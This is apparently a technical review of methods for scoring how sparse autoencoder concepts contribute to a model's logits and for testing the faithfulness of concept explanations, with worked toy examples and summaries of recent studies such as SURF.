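Fel and colleagues' appendix halves the integrated-gradients score, which a constant gradient doesn't justify, but halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged.

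They then proved that gradient × activation, integrated gradients, ablation and RISE achieve the best possible result on three tests. Two of the tests remove or add concepts in order of importance. The third removes random groups of concepts and correlates the fall in the logit with each group's total score. The proof uses additivity. Removing any group lowers the logit by exactly the sum of the group's contributions, so removing the largest contributions first lowers it fastest.

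The gradient alone can fail these tests because it doesn't account for how active a concept is. It ranks concept 1 first, but removing concept 2 lowers the logit more, to 2.0 rather than 2.1. Sobol indices can fail because squaring removes the sign. A third concept with a contribution of −3 would get the largest index, even though removing it would raise the logit.

The result applies only to a linear readout, and it takes the dictionary as given. At earlier layers, researchers have to choose a method for computing a concept's contribution, unless the network was built to be additive, like the one by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues.

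Below, F(u) is the logit as a function of the concept activations u, with the reconstruction error e held fixed. If g is the function computed by the remaining layers, F(u) = g(uV + e). The baseline r_i is the activation that represents the absence of concept i, usually zero.

### Projecting the concept onto the output weights

In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds therefore also reaches the output directly, without passing through the layers in between. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define a component's direct effect as the dot product of its output with the weights of the correct next token. For an SAE concept in the residual stream, the equivalent is

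direct contribution = u_i (v_i · w_t) / S

where w_t holds the output weights for token t and S is the scale that the model's final normalisation divides by, frozen at its value for this input. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. Without the activation and the scale, v_i · w_t shows which tokens the concept's direction promotes or suppresses. Applying the output weights to an intermediate layer in this way is known as the logit lens.

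The method takes very little compute because one matrix multiplication covers the whole dictionary. The logit-lens version doesn't even need an input. But the method assumes that no later layer uses the concept, which becomes less plausible the further the SAE is from the output.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show that output weights can be misleading. They looked for neurons and similar components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity in four language models, then tested which ones affected the model's true-or-false verdicts. One or two neurons in each model accounted for 53–57% of the total effect. Some of the others had no effect, and some pushed against the correct verdict.

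Products of weights between neighbouring layers have a similar limitation. They ignore biases and which concepts the input activates, so Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) describe them in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* as a summary of potential coupling rather than an exact causal contribution.

### Removing the concept

Ablation measures the effect on the logit directly:

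ablation score = F(u) − F(u with u_i replaced by r_i)

A positive score means the concept raises the logit. Each concept needs its own run of the remaining layers, except that inactive concepts need none when the baseline is zero. An input with 64 active concepts then needs 64 runs. The method requires no assumptions about the shape of F, but the modified activation may be one the model would never produce.

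A concept can also have a large score without carrying information. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied language models in which a few extremely large values stretch the activations along one main direction. An SAE can build this direction from several concepts whose other components cancel. Suppose two concepts have directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), and both have an activation of 5. Together they produce (8, 0), so a token with weights (0, 1) gets a logit of 0. Ablating the first concept leaves (4, −3) and lowers the logit to −3. The concept therefore scores 3, even though the second coordinate was 0 before the ablation.

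This seems to explain many of the largest ablation effects Delisle and Tan measured. In four models, removing only the part of each concept that lay outside the main direction caused 88–100% of the increase in loss. The concepts were also specific to one training run. In five of the ten models, 43.5–48 of the 50 most important concepts had no match in another run, compared with 19–27 of 50 random concepts.

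The severity of the problem depends on the model. In two Gemma models, where the main direction was less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 concepts had a match. When Delisle and Tan removed the main direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards, the share with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. They ranked concepts by effect on the loss, but cancellation can distort the score for a single logit in the same way.

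### Estimating the effect of removal from the gradient

The gradient ∂F/∂u_i is the slope of the logit as the concept's activation changes. Multiplying it by the distance to the baseline gives an estimate of the ablation score:

gradient × activation = (u_i − r_i) ∂F/∂u_i

One forward and one backward pass give this score for every concept at once. Researchers call it attribution patching when they use it to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with its value on another input. The score assumes the slope is constant between the activation and the baseline.

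Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse what happens when the slope changes. The largest missing term usually depends on the curvature of F. For a single concept with a baseline of zero,

ablation score ≈ u_i F′ − ½ u_i² F″

where F′ and F″ are the first and second derivatives with respect to u_i. Suppose F = u² and u = 3. Removing the concept lowers the logit by 9, but gradient × activation gives 3 × 6 = 18. The correction subtracts ½ × 9 × 2 = 9, which gives the right answer.

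Zhang and Wang also use the size of the correction relative to the estimate as a warning sign. Here this ratio is 9/18 = 0.5. A value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Computing the correction takes about three times as much computation as an ordinary backward pass, so they recommend applying it only to components with a high ratio.

On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that divides the change into five steps reduced the error by up to 82%. The tests covered attention heads and neurons, not SAE concepts. The correction also requires a smooth function, so it cannot detect a sharp bend like the one in ReLU.

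### Dividing the logit among the concepts

The contributions from ablation or the gradient need not add up to the logit. Integrated gradients guarantees completeness by averaging the slope along a straight path from the baseline to the actual activations:

IG_i = (u_i − r_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂u_i (r + α(u − r)) dα

At α = 0 every concept is at its baseline, and at α = 1 every concept has its actual value. The scores add up to F(u) − F(r). In practice, researchers approximate the integral with a sum over perhaps 30 or 50 steps, each needing a forward and a backward pass. The method assumes this path is sensible, although the model may never receive an input in which every concept is present at, say, 30% of its usual strength.

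If instead only one concept moves along the path while the others keep their actual values, the integral equals the ablation score exactly, because adding up the slope along a path gives the total change. This version approximates the effect of removing the concept rather than dividing the logit among the concepts. It also needs a separate path for each concept, so it takes much more computation.

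Shapley values avoid choosing a path by adding the concepts one at a time. *MinShap* (2026) gives the basic step for an SAE: keep the concepts in a set S, zero the rest, decode, run the remaining layers, then measure how much the output changes when concept i joins S. The Shapley value averages this change over all possible orders in which the n concepts could arrive:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [F(S with i) − F(S)]

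Here the sum covers every set S that leaves out concept i. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) lists four properties that only this rule satisfies together:

- The contributions add up to the output.
- Two players that contribute equally get equal scores.
- A player that contributes nothing gets zero.
- The scores for a sum of two outputs are the sums of the separate scores.

The number of sets to evaluate doubles with each active concept, so 64 concepts give 2⁶⁴ sets, or about 18 billion billion. KernelSHAP, which *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) describes, estimates Shapley values by sampling some of the sets and fitting a weighted linear regression to the results. Shapley values also rely on the model's output being meaningful for every combination of concepts, including combinations that never occur together.

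### Measuring a concept's share of the variance

Sobol indices, which CRAFT uses to rank its concepts, measure how much the logit varies when a concept's strength varies. The method multiplies each activation by a random number m_i between 0 and 1:

Sobol_i = E[ Var(F(u ⊙ m) | all m except m_i) ] / Var(F(u ⊙ m))

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each activation by its own random number. The numerator is the average variance that remains when every other concept is held fixed. The method needs no gradients, but it needs many forward passes, and more as the number of concepts grows. It assumes that concepts vary independently.

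A Sobol index has no sign and isn't in logit units, so it can't support a statement such as "this concept added 2.1 to the logit". The indices can also add up to more than 1, because variance from an interaction counts towards every concept involved.

### Two small nonlinear cases

Suppose two concepts have activations u₁ = u₂ = 1, and the baseline is zero. If the logit is ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1), it is 1 only when both concepts are present. If the logit is min(1, u₁ + u₂), either concept is enough to make it 1. The logit is 1 in both cases, and every method gives the two concepts equal scores.

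| Method | ReLU(u₁ + u₂ − 1) | min(1, u₁ + u₂) | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 1 | 0 | How far the logit falls if this concept goes and the other stays |
| Gradient × activation | 1 | 0 | The same fall, assuming that the current slope continues to zero |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | This concept's share of the logit as both concepts grow together from zero |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | The average rise when this concept arrives, over both orders |
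| Sobol index | 0.6 | 0.6 | The share of the logit's variance that involves this concept |

In the ReLU case, removing either concept lowers the logit from 1 to 0, and the slope at the current activations is 1. Along the integrated gradients path, the slope is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so its average is 0.5. For the Shapley value, a concept contributes 0 if it is added first and 1 if it is added second.

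In the other case, removing one concept changes nothing because the remaining one is enough, and the slope at the current activations is 0. The slope along the path is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. A concept contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second.

Ablation shows whether the model needs both concepts or only one, but its scores add up to 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, although the logit is 1 in both. Integrated gradients and Shapley values add up to the logit but cannot distinguish the two cases. Ablation is suited to finding out what would happen if a concept were missing, and the other two methods are suited to dividing up the whole logit. Reporting both kinds of score shows how the concepts interact.

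The agreement within each pair of methods depends on the numbers chosen. If u₂ is 0.5 instead of 1, the logit min(1, u₁ + u₂) is still 1, but all four methods differ:

| Method | Concept 1 (u₁ = 1) | Concept 2 (u₂ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Shapley value | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The gradient misses the effect of removing concept 1 because the logit is flat at the current activations and starts to fall only once concept 1's activation has been reduced far enough.

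*MinShap* takes a shortcut by assuming that a concept which adds nothing to a small set of concepts also adds nothing to a larger one. It describes this as plausible for SAEs because their concepts combine roughly additively, but notes that interactions can break the rule. The assumption fails in the ReLU case, where each concept adds nothing on its own but adds 1 once the other is present.

### How the methods compare on real SAE concepts

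*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) reports that the gradient can work well on real models. It compares gradient × activation with ablations of single concepts in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as recalling capitals and simple arithmetic. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases. Predictions based on how the concept's activation and the output vary together across prompts were right in only 17–35%. The comparison is somewhat harsh on these predictions, because they used only the final token and a prediction of no change counted as wrong.

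In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a 34.9% probability of completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical method ranked one concept first for this task, but ablating that concept barely changed the probability. Ablating the concept it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 40.3%. The gradient approximately predicted both results. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results.

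They also added multiples of a concept's direction to the activation. The gradient predicted the effect almost exactly for small changes, and its sign was nearly always right for changes as large as the concept's maximum activation. At five times that size, the actual effect usually differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted amount.

Gradients do much worse at predicting how one concept changes the concepts in the next layer. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested pairs of TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Setting one concept to zero changed which concepts the next SAE selected in 74–89% of cases. A gradient calculation that keeps the original selection cannot predict these changes, and for one pair of SAEs its median error was 74% of the size of the true change. Applying the TopK rule again to the predicted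 scores reduced the median error to 12%.

However, when Li fed the improved predictions back into the model, they predicted its choice between singular and plural verbs less accurately. The jumps come from the SAE's selection rule, which isn't part of the original model, and decoding them exaggerated the change in the model's activation. This problem therefore affects feature circuits, which trace links between concepts, more than a gradient directly from a concept to a logit.

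Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared three attribution methods on an SAE for GPT-2: SHAP (based on Shapley values), integrated gradients, and gradient × activation. They trained a small neural network to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the concept activations, then used each method to explain the network's output. The methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42–0.80.

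They agreed much less with the effect of increasing each concept's activation in GPT-2 itself. Xie and Al-Moubayed measured this effect by how much more likely the model was to predict "wonderful" than "awful" as the next word. The correlation with the size of the effect was 0.28 for both SHAP and integrated gradients and 0.20 for gradient × activation. No correlation with the direction of the effect differed significantly from zero.

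These results show that agreement between methods is weak evidence that any of them is right. They are less informative about how well the methods explain GPT-2's own logits, because the scores explained a separate classifier, which may use different concepts than GPT-2 uses to predict the next word. Guo and colleagues took the gradient of the model's own output, which may be why their predictions were much better.

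### Choosing the baseline

Zero is a natural baseline for an SAE concept because most concepts are inactive on most inputs. Comparing against the concept's average activation instead shows how the input differs from a typical one. Resampling uses the concept's activation on another input as the baseline.

These choices can change the size and sign of a score. Concept 2 in the toy example has an activation of 3 and adds 0.7 to the logit per unit of activation. Its contribution is 2.1 with a baseline of zero, 0.7 if the average activation is 2, and −1.4 if the replacement input has an activation of 5. Resampled scores therefore need to be averaged over many replacement inputs.

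With an average baseline, even an inactive concept can contribute to a logit. If its average activation is 0.5 and each unit of activation normally adds 0.7 to the logit, its absence contributes −0.35. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose an average baseline partly because about 87% of their SAE's activations were zero, and gradient × activation with a zero baseline would have scored all of these as zero.

The baseline also affects how much change in the logit there is to explain. For min(1, u₁ + u₂), a baseline of 0.5 for both concepts already gives a logit of 1, so integrated gradients and Shapley values give each concept 0 instead of 0.5.

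Ahmad and colleagues put the different kinds of ablation on a common scale, using pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true. On this scale, which they call the dose, a component's original activation is +1, its activation on the opposite prompt is −1 and the midpoint is 0. If a neuron's activation is 4 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, setting it to zero gives a dose of −3, well beyond the opposite prompt's −1. If an SAE concept is inactive on the false statement, setting it to zero gives a dose of −1. Zero ablation is therefore safer for sparse concepts than for ordinary neurons, although a concept that is active on almost every input has the same problem as a neuron.

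### Positions, reconstruction error and output scale

A concept has a separate activation at every token or image region, so researchers have to decide where to remove it. They can cover all positions by setting the activation to zero at each one or by summing the concept's gradient × activation scores. Looking only at the final token takes less compute but can miss most of the effect, because attention carries information forward from earlier tokens. In the GPT-2 and Gemma tests by Guo and colleagues, 29–37% of the selected concepts had a noticeable estimated effect even though the final-token method predicted almost none. Nearly all of these concepts were never active at the final token.

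The score and the intervention that tests it should also cover the same token positions. Xie and Al-Moubayed computed scores at the final token, and found that these matched the size of the measured effects better when they intervened only at that token than at every position.

The reconstruction error needs to be either kept both before and after an ablation or left out both times. Comparing the original activation with a reconstruction that lacks the concept would mix the effect of removing the concept with the effect of removing the error. Guo and colleagues keep the error in both runs, so the only difference from the original model is the missing concept. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) leave it out of both and compare the full reconstruction with the reconstruction minus one concept.

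In the toy example, the second class has weights (1, −4, 3), and its logit is 7 for the original activation and 2 for the reconstruction. Concept 2 contributes nothing to this logit, since (0, 0.6, 0.8) · (1, −4, 3) = 0, so removing it from the reconstruction leaves the logit at 2. Comparing that with the original 7 would wrongly attribute to the concept a drop of 5 that comes from the reconstruction error. Keeping the error in both runs gives the same score as leaving it out of both when the readout is linear, but the scores can differ when it isn't.

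A concept's score also depends on which output is explained. A concept that adds 2 to every logit contributes 2 to each but doesn't change the probabilities. Rushing and Nanda avoid this problem by subtracting the average logit. Another solution is to explain the difference between two logits, as Xie and Al-Moubayed do in their interventions. For ablation, gradient × activation, integrated gradients and Shapley values, a concept's score for this difference is its score for the first logit minus its score for the second.

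Probabilities are easier to interpret, but the same change in a logit affects them less when the model is confident. Lowering the first of two logits by 1 reduces its probability from 88% to 73% if the logits start at 4 and 2, but only from 99.97% to 99.91% if they start at 10 and 2. A logit difference is usually better for comparing concepts across inputs, while a probability shows whether the effect matters for the model's answer.

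### Self-repair

Later layers sometimes compensate when researchers remove part of a model, which makes the removed part look less important than it is. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to produce this effect.

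Rushing and Nanda measured the effect for individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit directly, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in many later heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied a lot between tokens. Sometimes it was larger than the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction.

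Part of the compensation comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If S and S′ are the scales before and after the ablation,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the ratio is 1.02 and the direct effect falls by 0.5, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. When they resampled one head's output, the scale shrank on 91% of the tokens where that head mattered most. When they set the output to zero, it shrank on all of them. The choice of baseline therefore affects how much self-repair appears.

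Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair occurs because the compensating components were already working against the removed one, and ablation only stops this opposition. They disagree with Rushing and Nanda, who thought self-repair was too noisy to have a single explanation. To test their account, Ahmad and colleagues gradually changed the activation of the main verdict neurons and measured the contribution of later components at each step. If a component were a backup that switches on after damage, its contribution should stay flat and then rise.

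The later components' contributions changed roughly linearly as the main neurons' signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses of this weakening predicted the results at two other doses well, explaining 65–91% of the variation depending on the model. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope: 52 changed in the opposite direction to the main neurons' signal, and 16 changed in the same direction. Ahmad and colleagues had selected the components for their links to words about truth, so these proportions may not hold for other components. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation in the cases they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda estimated.

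The studies of self-repair removed layers, heads and neurons, not SAE concepts. The effect of removing a concept passes through the same kinds of later layers, so similar compensation is likely, but its size is unknown.

Comparing several scores for the same concept can help identify the kind of compensation. Suppose a concept has activation u = 2 and directly adds u to a logit. If a later neuron always cancels 40% of this, the logit is 0.6u. Direct logit attribution then gives 2, while ablation and gradient × activation both give 1.2. Suppose instead that a backup adds 0.8 × ReLU(1 − u), so it is active only when u falls below 1. Ablation still gives 1.2, but gradient × activation now gives 2, as does direct logit attribution. A gap between direct logit attribution and the other two scores therefore suggests that a later component cancels a constant share of the direct effect. A gap between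 gradient × activation and ablation suggests that another component's response changes as the concept is removed.

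## Checking importance scores by deletion, surrogates and randomisation

Different methods can give the same concept different scores, so researchers need ways to check the scores against the model. A deletion test removes the highest-scoring concepts and measures how quickly the output falls. A surrogate test leaves the model unchanged and predicts its output from the explanation alone. Kumar and Ahuja argue that deletion tests do not properly measure faithfulness and that earlier surrogate tests fail a simple check with random explanations. Their replacement, SURF (Surrogate Faithfulness), avoids several of these problems but works only at a model's final layer.

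### The concept deletion test

The test takes one image and one class, and has five steps:

1. **Rank:** score every active concept and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. **Remove:** set the top concept's activation to zero.
3. **Rerun:** run the remaining layers and record the class's logit.
4. **Plot:** keep removing concepts in order, and plot the logit against the number removed.
5. **Compare:** repeat the test with scores from another method. The better ranking gives the curve that falls faster and has less area under it.

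Researchers then average the areas over many images. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) calls this test C-Deletion. An insertion test instead adds concepts in order of importance, so a larger area is better. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) gradually removes a single concept by subtracting a growing fraction of it from the last layer's activation.

In the toy example, concepts 1 and 2 contribute 2.0 and 2.1 to the logit, and the reconstruction error adds −0.1. Removing concept 2 and then concept 1 lowers the logit from 4.0 to 1.9 and then to −0.1. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the area under the deletion curve is 1.925. In the opposite order, the logit falls from 4.0 to 2.0 and then to −0.1, and the area is 1.975.

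The test uses only the order of the scores. Scores of 20 and 21 would produce the same curve as 2.0 and 2.1, so a good curve doesn't show that a concept added 2.1 to the logit.

Other deletion tests remove concepts from the input image or the model's weights. The ACE paper turned a concept's pixels grey and measured the classifier's accuracy. Later methods filled the pixels in with plausible content, masked them so that the network ignored them, or set model weights to zero. Tests that remove pixels also depend on locating the concept correctly in the image, so a poor result may come from an inaccurate map of the concept rather than an inaccurate importance score.

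### Removal can be incomplete or disturb other concepts

Kumar and Ahuja's first objection is that no method for deleting a concept is generally accepted. Deletion should remove all of the concept and nothing else, but this is often impossible when the directions of two concepts overlap.

The alternative toy dictionary from earlier shows the problem. It reconstructs the activation as 2.5 × (0.8, 0.36, 0.48) + 1.5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8). Deleting the first concept can mean dropping its term from the sum or removing everything in the activation that points in its direction. The table shows the results for the class with weights (1, 0.5, 0.5). "Match" is the dot product of the activation with a concept's direction.

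| | Match with deleted concept | Match with other concept | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 3.40 | 3.00 | 4.10 |
| Drop the concept's term | 0.90 | 1.50 | 1.05 |
| Remove its whole direction | 0 | 0.96 | −0.05 |

Dropping the concept's term lowers the logit by 3.05 but leaves some of the concept behind, because the other concept points partly in the same direction. Removing the whole direction lowers the logit by 4.15, because it removes what was left of the concept along with the part of the other concept that lies in that direction.

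In *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, an earlier version of the SURF study, Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025) tested this on a photograph of a face. They extracted 12 concepts with each of three methods: clustering, non-negative factorisation and principal component analysis (PCA). They then deleted the concepts in a fixed order but varied how they deleted them.

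The area under the curve changed substantially for all three methods. With clustering, setting activations to zero made the probability of "face" fall fastest, which suggested that the concepts were fairly faithful. Replacing them with an average activation made it fall more slowly, which suggested the opposite. With PCA, dropping every concept's term left the average face activation, which still contains much information about faces. The experiment used only one image and no SAE, so it shows that the choice can matter but not how much for SAE concepts.

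Researchers can measure both kinds of failure. *ESSI* (2026) tests removing SAE concepts from an image generator. For each of 20 objects, it regenerates 50 images meant to show the object and 950 meant to show something else. One score is the share of the 50 in which a classifier no longer recognises the object. Two others measure whether the other 950 still show the right object and the right style. A deletion test that reported similar scores would show whether a fall in the logit came from the intended concept.

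### Edited activations may be unrealistic

The other objection is that deletion can produce an activation that no real image would produce. The later layers were not trained on such activations, so the change in the logit may be a poor measure of how the model uses the concept on real images. Kumar and Ahuja also cite a study in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its reliance on undesirable features from explanation methods.

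To see whether deletion causes this problem, Kumar and colleagues removed ten concepts one at a time from an intermediate layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier. After each deletion, a separate detector tested whether the activations still resembled ordinary ones. The number of unusual activations rose clearly for concepts found by clustering or by factorisation. For factorisation, most of the increase came after the seventh deletion, so the early part of a curve may be more trustworthy than the rest.

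PCA produced no unusual activations because its deletions moved each activation towards the average. However, the detector may have missed some unrealistic cases, since it also accepted an activation of all zeros, which a real photograph is unlikely to produce.

Tests that delete pixels have the same difficulty. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes several responses. ROAR retrains the model on the edited images so that they are no longer unfamiliar, but this tests a different model from the one that produced the explanation. Researchers found that the shape of the deleted area could itself reveal the class, and their test, ROAD, fills in the missing pixels instead of retraining. Two later tests, F-Fidelity and GOAR, are also designed to make the evaluation more robust to unfamiliar inputs.

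The objection is much weaker when only a linear layer follows the concepts, because each edit then changes the logit by a fixed amount, whether or not the activation is realistic. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this. Fel and colleagues proved that several scoring methods give the best possible deletion curve in this same setting.

### What defenders of deletion can answer

SAE concepts may be better suited to deletion than the concepts in these experiments, because zero is an ordinary value for most of them. Deleting more concepts weakens this advantage, because a code with almost no active concepts is unusual even if each zero is normal on its own.

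It also fails for concepts that are always active. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found a few of these at early layers, and deleting them made accuracy collapse suddenly. They think these concepts represent the average activation. When they repeated the test without deleting these concepts, the collapse disappeared, and their own scores still gave the steepest curves.

Another way to defend the test is to compare scoring methods only on the same concepts from the same layer, as Parchami-Araghi and colleagues recommend. In the toy example, both dictionaries reconstruct the activation identically and rank their concepts correctly. But the alternative dictionary puts 3.05 of the logit into one concept, so its curve falls from 4.0 to 0.95 to −0.1, and its area is 1.45, compared with 1.925 for the original dictionary. Changing the dictionary therefore changes the area almost ten times as much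 as ranking the original concepts in the wrong order.

Deletion and insertion scores can also depend on the number of concepts. *FACE* (2025) varied this number from 5 to 50 for a smaller image classifier. On two of its three datasets, the scores improved sharply up to about 25 concepts and then levelled off. A method could therefore look more faithful just because it used more concepts.

Kumar and colleagues think a good test should work for a single explanation, not only for comparing methods. They also think developers could tune their concepts to do well under a particular kind of deletion. Using a fixed set of concepts makes such tuning harder, but deletion can still produce unrealistic activations. The combinations of concepts deleted along the way differ between rankings, and some combinations may disturb the model more than others.

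A matched random control addresses this more directly by removing the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The study of video anomaly detectors uses such a control for the parts of the input it deletes. Suppose removing the ten highest-ranked concepts lowers a logit by 5.0. If removing ten random concepts lowers it by 4.5, most of the fall may come from general damage. If the random removal lowers it by only 0.2, the effect is specific to the highest-ranked concepts. For SAEs, the random concepts should also be active on the image and have a similar total activation to the ranked ones, since removing an inactive concept does nothing.

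A fair comparison also needs well-estimated scores. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested Sobol indices on dictionaries of 8,192 to 16,384 concepts. CRAFT used 32 sampling designs for a few concepts per class, but they had enough compute for only four, which still required more than 32,000 runs per image. A poor curve for Sobol indices may therefore be partly due to rough estimates.

Finally, deletion measures what the model does when a concept is missing, which a surrogate cannot measure. The result may be hard to interpret, but it is the relevant quantity for anyone who plans to edit the model by removing that concept.

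### SURF's linear surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja discuss two earlier surrogate tests. ICE-Eval rebuilds the activation from the concepts and passes it through the original classifier. C-SHAP-Eval trains a two-layer network to rebuild the activation. This second test comes from ConceptSHAP, a method that scores concepts with Shapley values.

Kumar and Ahuja set three requirements for a surrogate test:

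- The surrogate should be simple, because it represents the calculation a reader must do to get from the explanation to the prediction.
- It should use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores.
- The test should measure errors on every class, not just the predicted or correct one.

The two earlier tests, ICE-Eval and C-SHAP-Eval, meet none of these requirements. Neither uses the importance scores, so neither can detect errors in them.

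SURF's surrogate copies the form of a linear classifier. A linear layer computes the logit of class c as h · w_c + b_c, where h is the final activation, w_c holds the class's weights and b_c is its bias. This is the same as

y_c = ‖w_c‖ × (h · w_c / ‖w_c‖) + b_c

The term in brackets measures how strongly h points in the class's direction, and ‖w_c‖ acts as the importance of that direction. SURF replaces the single direction with the concepts from an explanation:

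ŷ_c = Σ_k α_{c,k} z_k + b_c

where z_k is the strength of concept k and α_{c,k} is its importance for class c. The surrogate has no trainable parameters of its own.

SURF then reports two errors, averaged over N test images. For C classes, they are

logit error = (1/NC) Σ_images Σ_c |y_c − ŷ_c|

probability error = (1/2N) Σ_images Σ_c |p_c − p̂_c|

where p and p̂ are the probabilities from the model and the surrogate. The probability error runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that would have to move between classes to make the two predictions match. Kumar and Ahuja call it an Earth Mover's Distance.

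The two errors can differ a lot:

| Model's logits | Surrogate's logits | Logit error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2 | 3, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4, 2 | 4, 3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 10, 0, 0 | 10, 3, −3 | 2.0 | 0.001 |

Adding the same amount to every logit changes the logit error but not the probability error. A mistake about unlikely classes can also produce a large logit error but almost no probability error. The probability error is more useful for judging whether the surrogate gives the right prediction, and the logit error is more useful for judging whether it accounts for every class.

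### Checking the measures with random explanations

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose order of faithfulness they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a dataset of photographs in 101 categories.

- **Perfect:** each class has one concept, the direction of the classifier's own weights for that class. Its importance is the length of the weight vector.
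- **Random importances:** the directions stay the same, but the importances are random numbers between 0 and 1.
- **Fully random:** the directions are random too.

A good measure should give the perfect explanation the best score and the fully random one the worst. The table shows averages over ten runs. "Same top class" is how often the surrogate and the model gave the same prediction.

| Measure | Explanation | Same top class | Logit error | Probability error |
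|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | Perfect | 100% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| | Random importances | 97.5% | 2.70 | 0.862 |
| | Fully random | 1.3% | 3.17 | 0.883 |
| ICE-Eval | Perfect | 100% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| | Random importances | 100% | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| | Fully random | 3.3% | 3.17 | 0.882 |
| C-SHAP-Eval | Perfect | 9.0% | 1.97 | 0.865 |
| | Random importances | 9.0% | 1.97 | 0.865 |
| | Fully random | 97.6% | 168.2 | 0.125 |

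ICE-Eval gives a perfect score even when the importances are random, because it never uses them. C-SHAP-Eval does worse, since its agreement on the top class rises from 9.0% to 97.6% when everything in the explanation is random. Its surrogate has about a million trainable parameters, so a high score may reflect what the surrogate learned rather than what the explanation contains. These figures come from a version trained to match the model's probabilities; one trained to match the logits agreed on the top class only about 6% of the time for all three explanations.

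The C-SHAP-Eval results also show why SURF needs both its probability error and its logit error. The probability error improves from 0.865 to 0.125 for the random explanation, so only the very large logit error reveals the problem. Top-class agreement has a different weakness. With random importances, SURF's surrogate still finds the right class 97.5% of the time, even though it assigns most of the probability to other classes.

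SURF passes the check, but the check favours it. The perfect explanation consists of the classifier's own weights, and SURF's surrogate has the same form as the classifier, so its error is zero by construction. The check also uses only extreme cases, so it doesn't show that SURF can detect a small mistake in the importances.

Kumar and Ahuja didn't include deletion tests in this comparison, so their case against deletion depends on the two objections above, not on a failed randomisation check. A deletion test would probably detect random importance scores if each class had several concepts, since a random ranking usually gives a flatter curve.

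### The Caltech-101 benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja next used SURF to compare seven methods on the same classifier, with five concepts per class. Besides ICE, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP, they tested CDISCO, which finds directions with a matrix factorisation and scores them with gradients. They also tested MCD, which represents each concept by a group of directions, and HU-MCD, a variant that finds concepts in image segments.

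The SAE was a TopK model with five concepts active at a time. All classes shared its 505 concepts, the same total as five concepts for each of 101 classes. Rank correlation in the table is 1 if the surrogate puts all the classes in the same order as the model and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The last row repeats SURF's result for the fully random explanation.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class | Rank correlation |
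|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% | 0.149 |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% | 0.145 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% | 0.005 |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% | 0.093 |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| Fully random | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% | 0.00 |

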